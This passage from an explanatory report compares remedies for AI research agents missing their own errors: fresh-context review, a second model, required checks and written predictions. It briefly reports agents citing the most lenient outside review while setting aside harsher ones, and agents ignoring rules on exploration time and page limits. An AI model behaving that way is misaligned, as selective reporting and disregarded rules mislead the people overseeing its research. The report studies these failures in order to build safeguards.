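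The most relevant result for research agents is about errors that models made on their own. Tsui collected mistakes that models had left uncorrected and showed them to the same models as someone else's work. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The blind spot is large for errors the experimenter inserted partly because the model could have answered correctly in the first place. When a model makes the error itself, it often lacks the knowledge to see what is wrong, and attributing the error to someone else doesn't provide that knowledge.

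The strongest current models reason before they answer, so the original blind spot may matter much less for them. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still missed most of the defects in Foresight-SWE, even with high reasoning effort. Correcting a wrong sum is easier than realising that a working program will fail on a kind of input nobody has mentioned.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

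#### A fresh context

A new session of the same model doesn't see the conversation that produced the work, so the earlier reasoning can't influence it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with a total of 30 code samples, documents and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with five planted errors in each.

| Reviewer | Recall | Findings that match a planted error |
|---|---|---|
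| New session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| New session, work and original instructions | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |

The new session did better than a second review in the same session, but not significantly better than a single review in the same session. An earlier version of the paper claimed an advantage over both. Song withdrew part of that claim after finding that most of the findings in one run appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files, which made it impossible to confirm that the model had written them. The remaining records have no raw model output either. The errors were also planted, not made by the model, so the test doesn't show whether a new session would share the misunderstanding behind an error the model made on its own.

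A fresh context is easy to set up, and in the two research projects, the reviewing agents that saw only the PDF raised the right objections. But there is only weak evidence that the fresh context was the reason. In the X-ray experiment, a new session might ask how many patients there are, because it has not seen the assumption that every image shows a different patient. If the model makes that assumption whenever it sees a folder of images, the new session will make it too.

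#### A different model

Using a different model to check an experiment may help because it may have different habits from the first. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, combining different models found more errors, but rerunning the same model did not. In Dong's comparison, a program and a model acting as auditors also caught different faults. Both tests used planted errors, so they only suggest that a second model would catch mistakes the first one makes in its own work.

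Using several reviewers creates another problem if the agent chooses which one to believe. The agents in the two research projects could send drafts to outside reviewing tools, and the most lenient tool recommended accepting early versions. Both agents cited the favourable review as important context in their final reports, although the other reviews were much more negative. A laboratory could avoid this by having a person or a separate agent decide which objections the working agent must resolve.

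#### Required sanity checks

A required check runs whether or not the agent suspects a problem. A laboratory could require two tests described earlier: training on ten images until the network memorises them, and repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels. Such checks also provide the outside feedback that self-correction seems to need. A small example from real research is the instruction to double-check helper agents, which worked in all five known cases.

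However, agents don't reliably follow instructions over several days. Both research agents acknowledged rules about how long to explore before settling on an idea, then ignored them, and both exceeded the page limit. It is therefore safer for a program to run the checks and block the next step if one fails. This catches only errors that somebody has anticipated, and a check with a strict threshold will also stop some sound experiments.

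#### Written predictions

An agent can also write down the range of scores it expects before a run and investigate any result outside it. This gives it a reason to question a surprisingly good score. In the example with 100 experiments, suppose every bug moves the score outside the predicted range. The agent would then find 80% of the bugs that raise the score and 80% of those that lower it, leaving 8 bugs instead of 24. It would also spend time investigating methods that worked better than expected.

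The two research projects offer little evidence on whether registering hypotheses works. GPT-5.6 Sol registered its hypotheses in the second attempt at the tabular project and honestly reported a negative result, but its experiments were still too small to support a conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues did not run a version without registration, so its effect is unknown. A prediction can also contain the same mistake as the experiment. If the agent has read many papers that split X-rays by image and report 97% accuracy, it will predict about 97%, and its own result, inflated by the same leakage, will look normal.
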